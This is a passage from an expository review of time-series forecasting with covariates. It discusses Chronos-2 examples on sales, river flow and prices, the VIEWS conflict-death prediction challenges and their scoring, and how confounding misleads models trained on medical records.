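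Forecasts became less accurate when covariates took new values, but the results don't show that using the covariates caused the loss of accuracy. A flood is harder to forecast than a normal week, with or without upstream data. To separate the effect of using covariates from the difficulty of the period, Pan and colleagues would have needed to run the same models without covariates or include a naive forecast, but they did neither.

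Theory nevertheless predicts a loss of accuracy, because any error in a covariate's estimated effect matters more when the covariate moves far from its mean. A good model should at least become less certain. In *Chronos-2*, an extended version of the 2025 report, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) gave the model a schedule in which a shop ran promotions every day, which the shop had never done before. The model forecast high sales but with a considerably wider range of outcomes. This is a single illustration, and the shop never tried the schedule, so nobody knows whether the range was wide enough.

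### Deaths in armed conflict

The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a research project, has organised two competitions to forecast deaths in armed conflict. In the first, teams forecast the change in the number of deaths, so the baseline was a forecast of no change. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that this baseline beat most of the models on common measures of accuracy. A few complex models with large amounts of data beat it. But even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful places, where a warning would be most valuable.

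Violence is rare, so it is hard to show a gain from any covariate. In 87% of country-months, nobody dies in a conflict involving a state. When VIEWS divides Africa and the Middle East into cells about 55 kilometres wide, the share is 99% of cell-months.

If a peaceful country has a 1% chance of an outbreak next month that would kill 120 people, the expected number of deaths is 1.2. The no-change forecast is zero, and its MSFE is $0.01 \times 120^2 = 144$. A forecaster who knows the risk exactly and predicts 1.2 has an MSFE of 142.6, only 1% lower.

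Now suppose a covariate, such as the tone of local news, picks out a tenth of these countries, and all the outbreaks happen among them. The risk is then 10% in those countries and zero elsewhere. This warning would be extremely useful, but forecasts of 12 deaths in the countries at risk and zero in the others would lower the MSFE by only 10%, to 129.6. The average absolute error would rise from 1.2 with the no-change forecast to 2.2, because nine out of ten warnings would be followed by peace.

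For this reason, the 2023/24 competition required entrants to forecast the whole range of possible outcomes instead of a single number. Hegre and colleagues compare a forecast that gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths with another that gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one death. Their means are 1.2 and 0.6 deaths, so they look similar as point forecasts, but a government would respond to them very differently.

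The competition also scored forecasts of the number of deaths, whereas the first competition had used its logarithm. An earlier draft, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), explains that scoring the number itself probably rewards models that raise their forecasts slightly above zero.

Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts of conflict deaths for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. The organisers supplied about 100 predictors for each level of analysis. Two entries used only each country's own record of deaths. One took quantiles of the recent monthly figures, and the other fitted a standard count distribution to them. These are close to naive forecasts with a range of uncertainty added. They can do well where a conflict continues or peace holds, but by design they cannot predict an outbreak or a new trend. Other entries tried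 to predict such changes with covariates. One combined the history of conflict with 15 topics from a large collection of news articles.

The organisers also collected forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, because a single year gives little evidence and scores vary a lot over time. They planned to give these forecasts about as much weight as those for 2024–25. The earlier years are a weaker test because the teams could already know what had happened.

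### What separates these fields?

Covariates help more when their future values are known. In an electricity demand example from Ansari and colleagues, Chronos-2 forecast the same series three times. Its error was largest without weather data, smaller with past weather, and smallest with the weather for the forecast period as well. In t0-alpha's results, known future covariates reduced the loss by 10% and past-only ones by 4%, though on different tasks.

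A known covariate can also make a structural break predictable. When a shop closes for several weeks, its sales drop to zero, and a univariate model has no information about how long the closure will last. In another of Ansari and colleagues' examples, Chronos-2 received the shop's opening dates, so it forecast zero sales during the closure and a recovery on the right day.

Covariates also help when they have a stable physical link to the target. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on river flow in 1,582 German catchments, using recorded weather. They scored the model as 1 minus the ratio of its MSFE to that of the average flow. The median score was 0.15 without weather data and 0.68 with them, so the typical relative MSFE fell from 0.85 to 0.32. Neural networks that hydrologists had trained on these rivers reached 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched them after extra training on the same data.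 The weather was again an ex-post covariate, so a real forecast of next week's flow would gain less. Pan and colleagues' river data also show that forecasts can still fail in extremes despite a physical link. Upstream gauges miss rain that falls further down, and the time water takes to travel between gauges varies.

Related series can add information even without covariates. Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. Chronos-2 did about as well as standard univariate methods when it forecast each component separately, but it beat them on most components, three and twelve months ahead, when it forecast related products together. It also forecast respiratory infections better when it used data from 31 European countries together. But on the 35 fev-bench tasks with several targets, forecasting them jointly raised its skill score only from 54.4%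 to 55.0%. Related series seem to help most when each one is short, as monthly price series are.

The amount of data also differs greatly between fields. The electricity price series in fev-bench have more than 52,000 hourly values, of which Chronos-2 can use 8,192. The benchmark's quarterly series for the US economy have 266 values. By the earlier break-even rule, a covariate in a regression must explain about 0.01% of the target's variance to be worth estimating from 8,192 independent observations, and about 0.4% from 266. Neighbouring hours are not independent, which narrows the gap, but an hourly series still shows the same daily pattern hundreds of times. Conflict forecasters have few outbreaks to learn from, and the date of the next one is not known in advance.

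In medicine, the future treatment is often known, but its link with the outcome can mislead, as in the earlier example of interest rates and a weak currency. Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to patients whose pressure is falling, so in hospital records the drug may be associated with low blood pressure. A model that learns this pattern can forecast well as long as doctors keep making the same decisions, but it would wrongly predict what would happen if a patient received the drug for some other reason.
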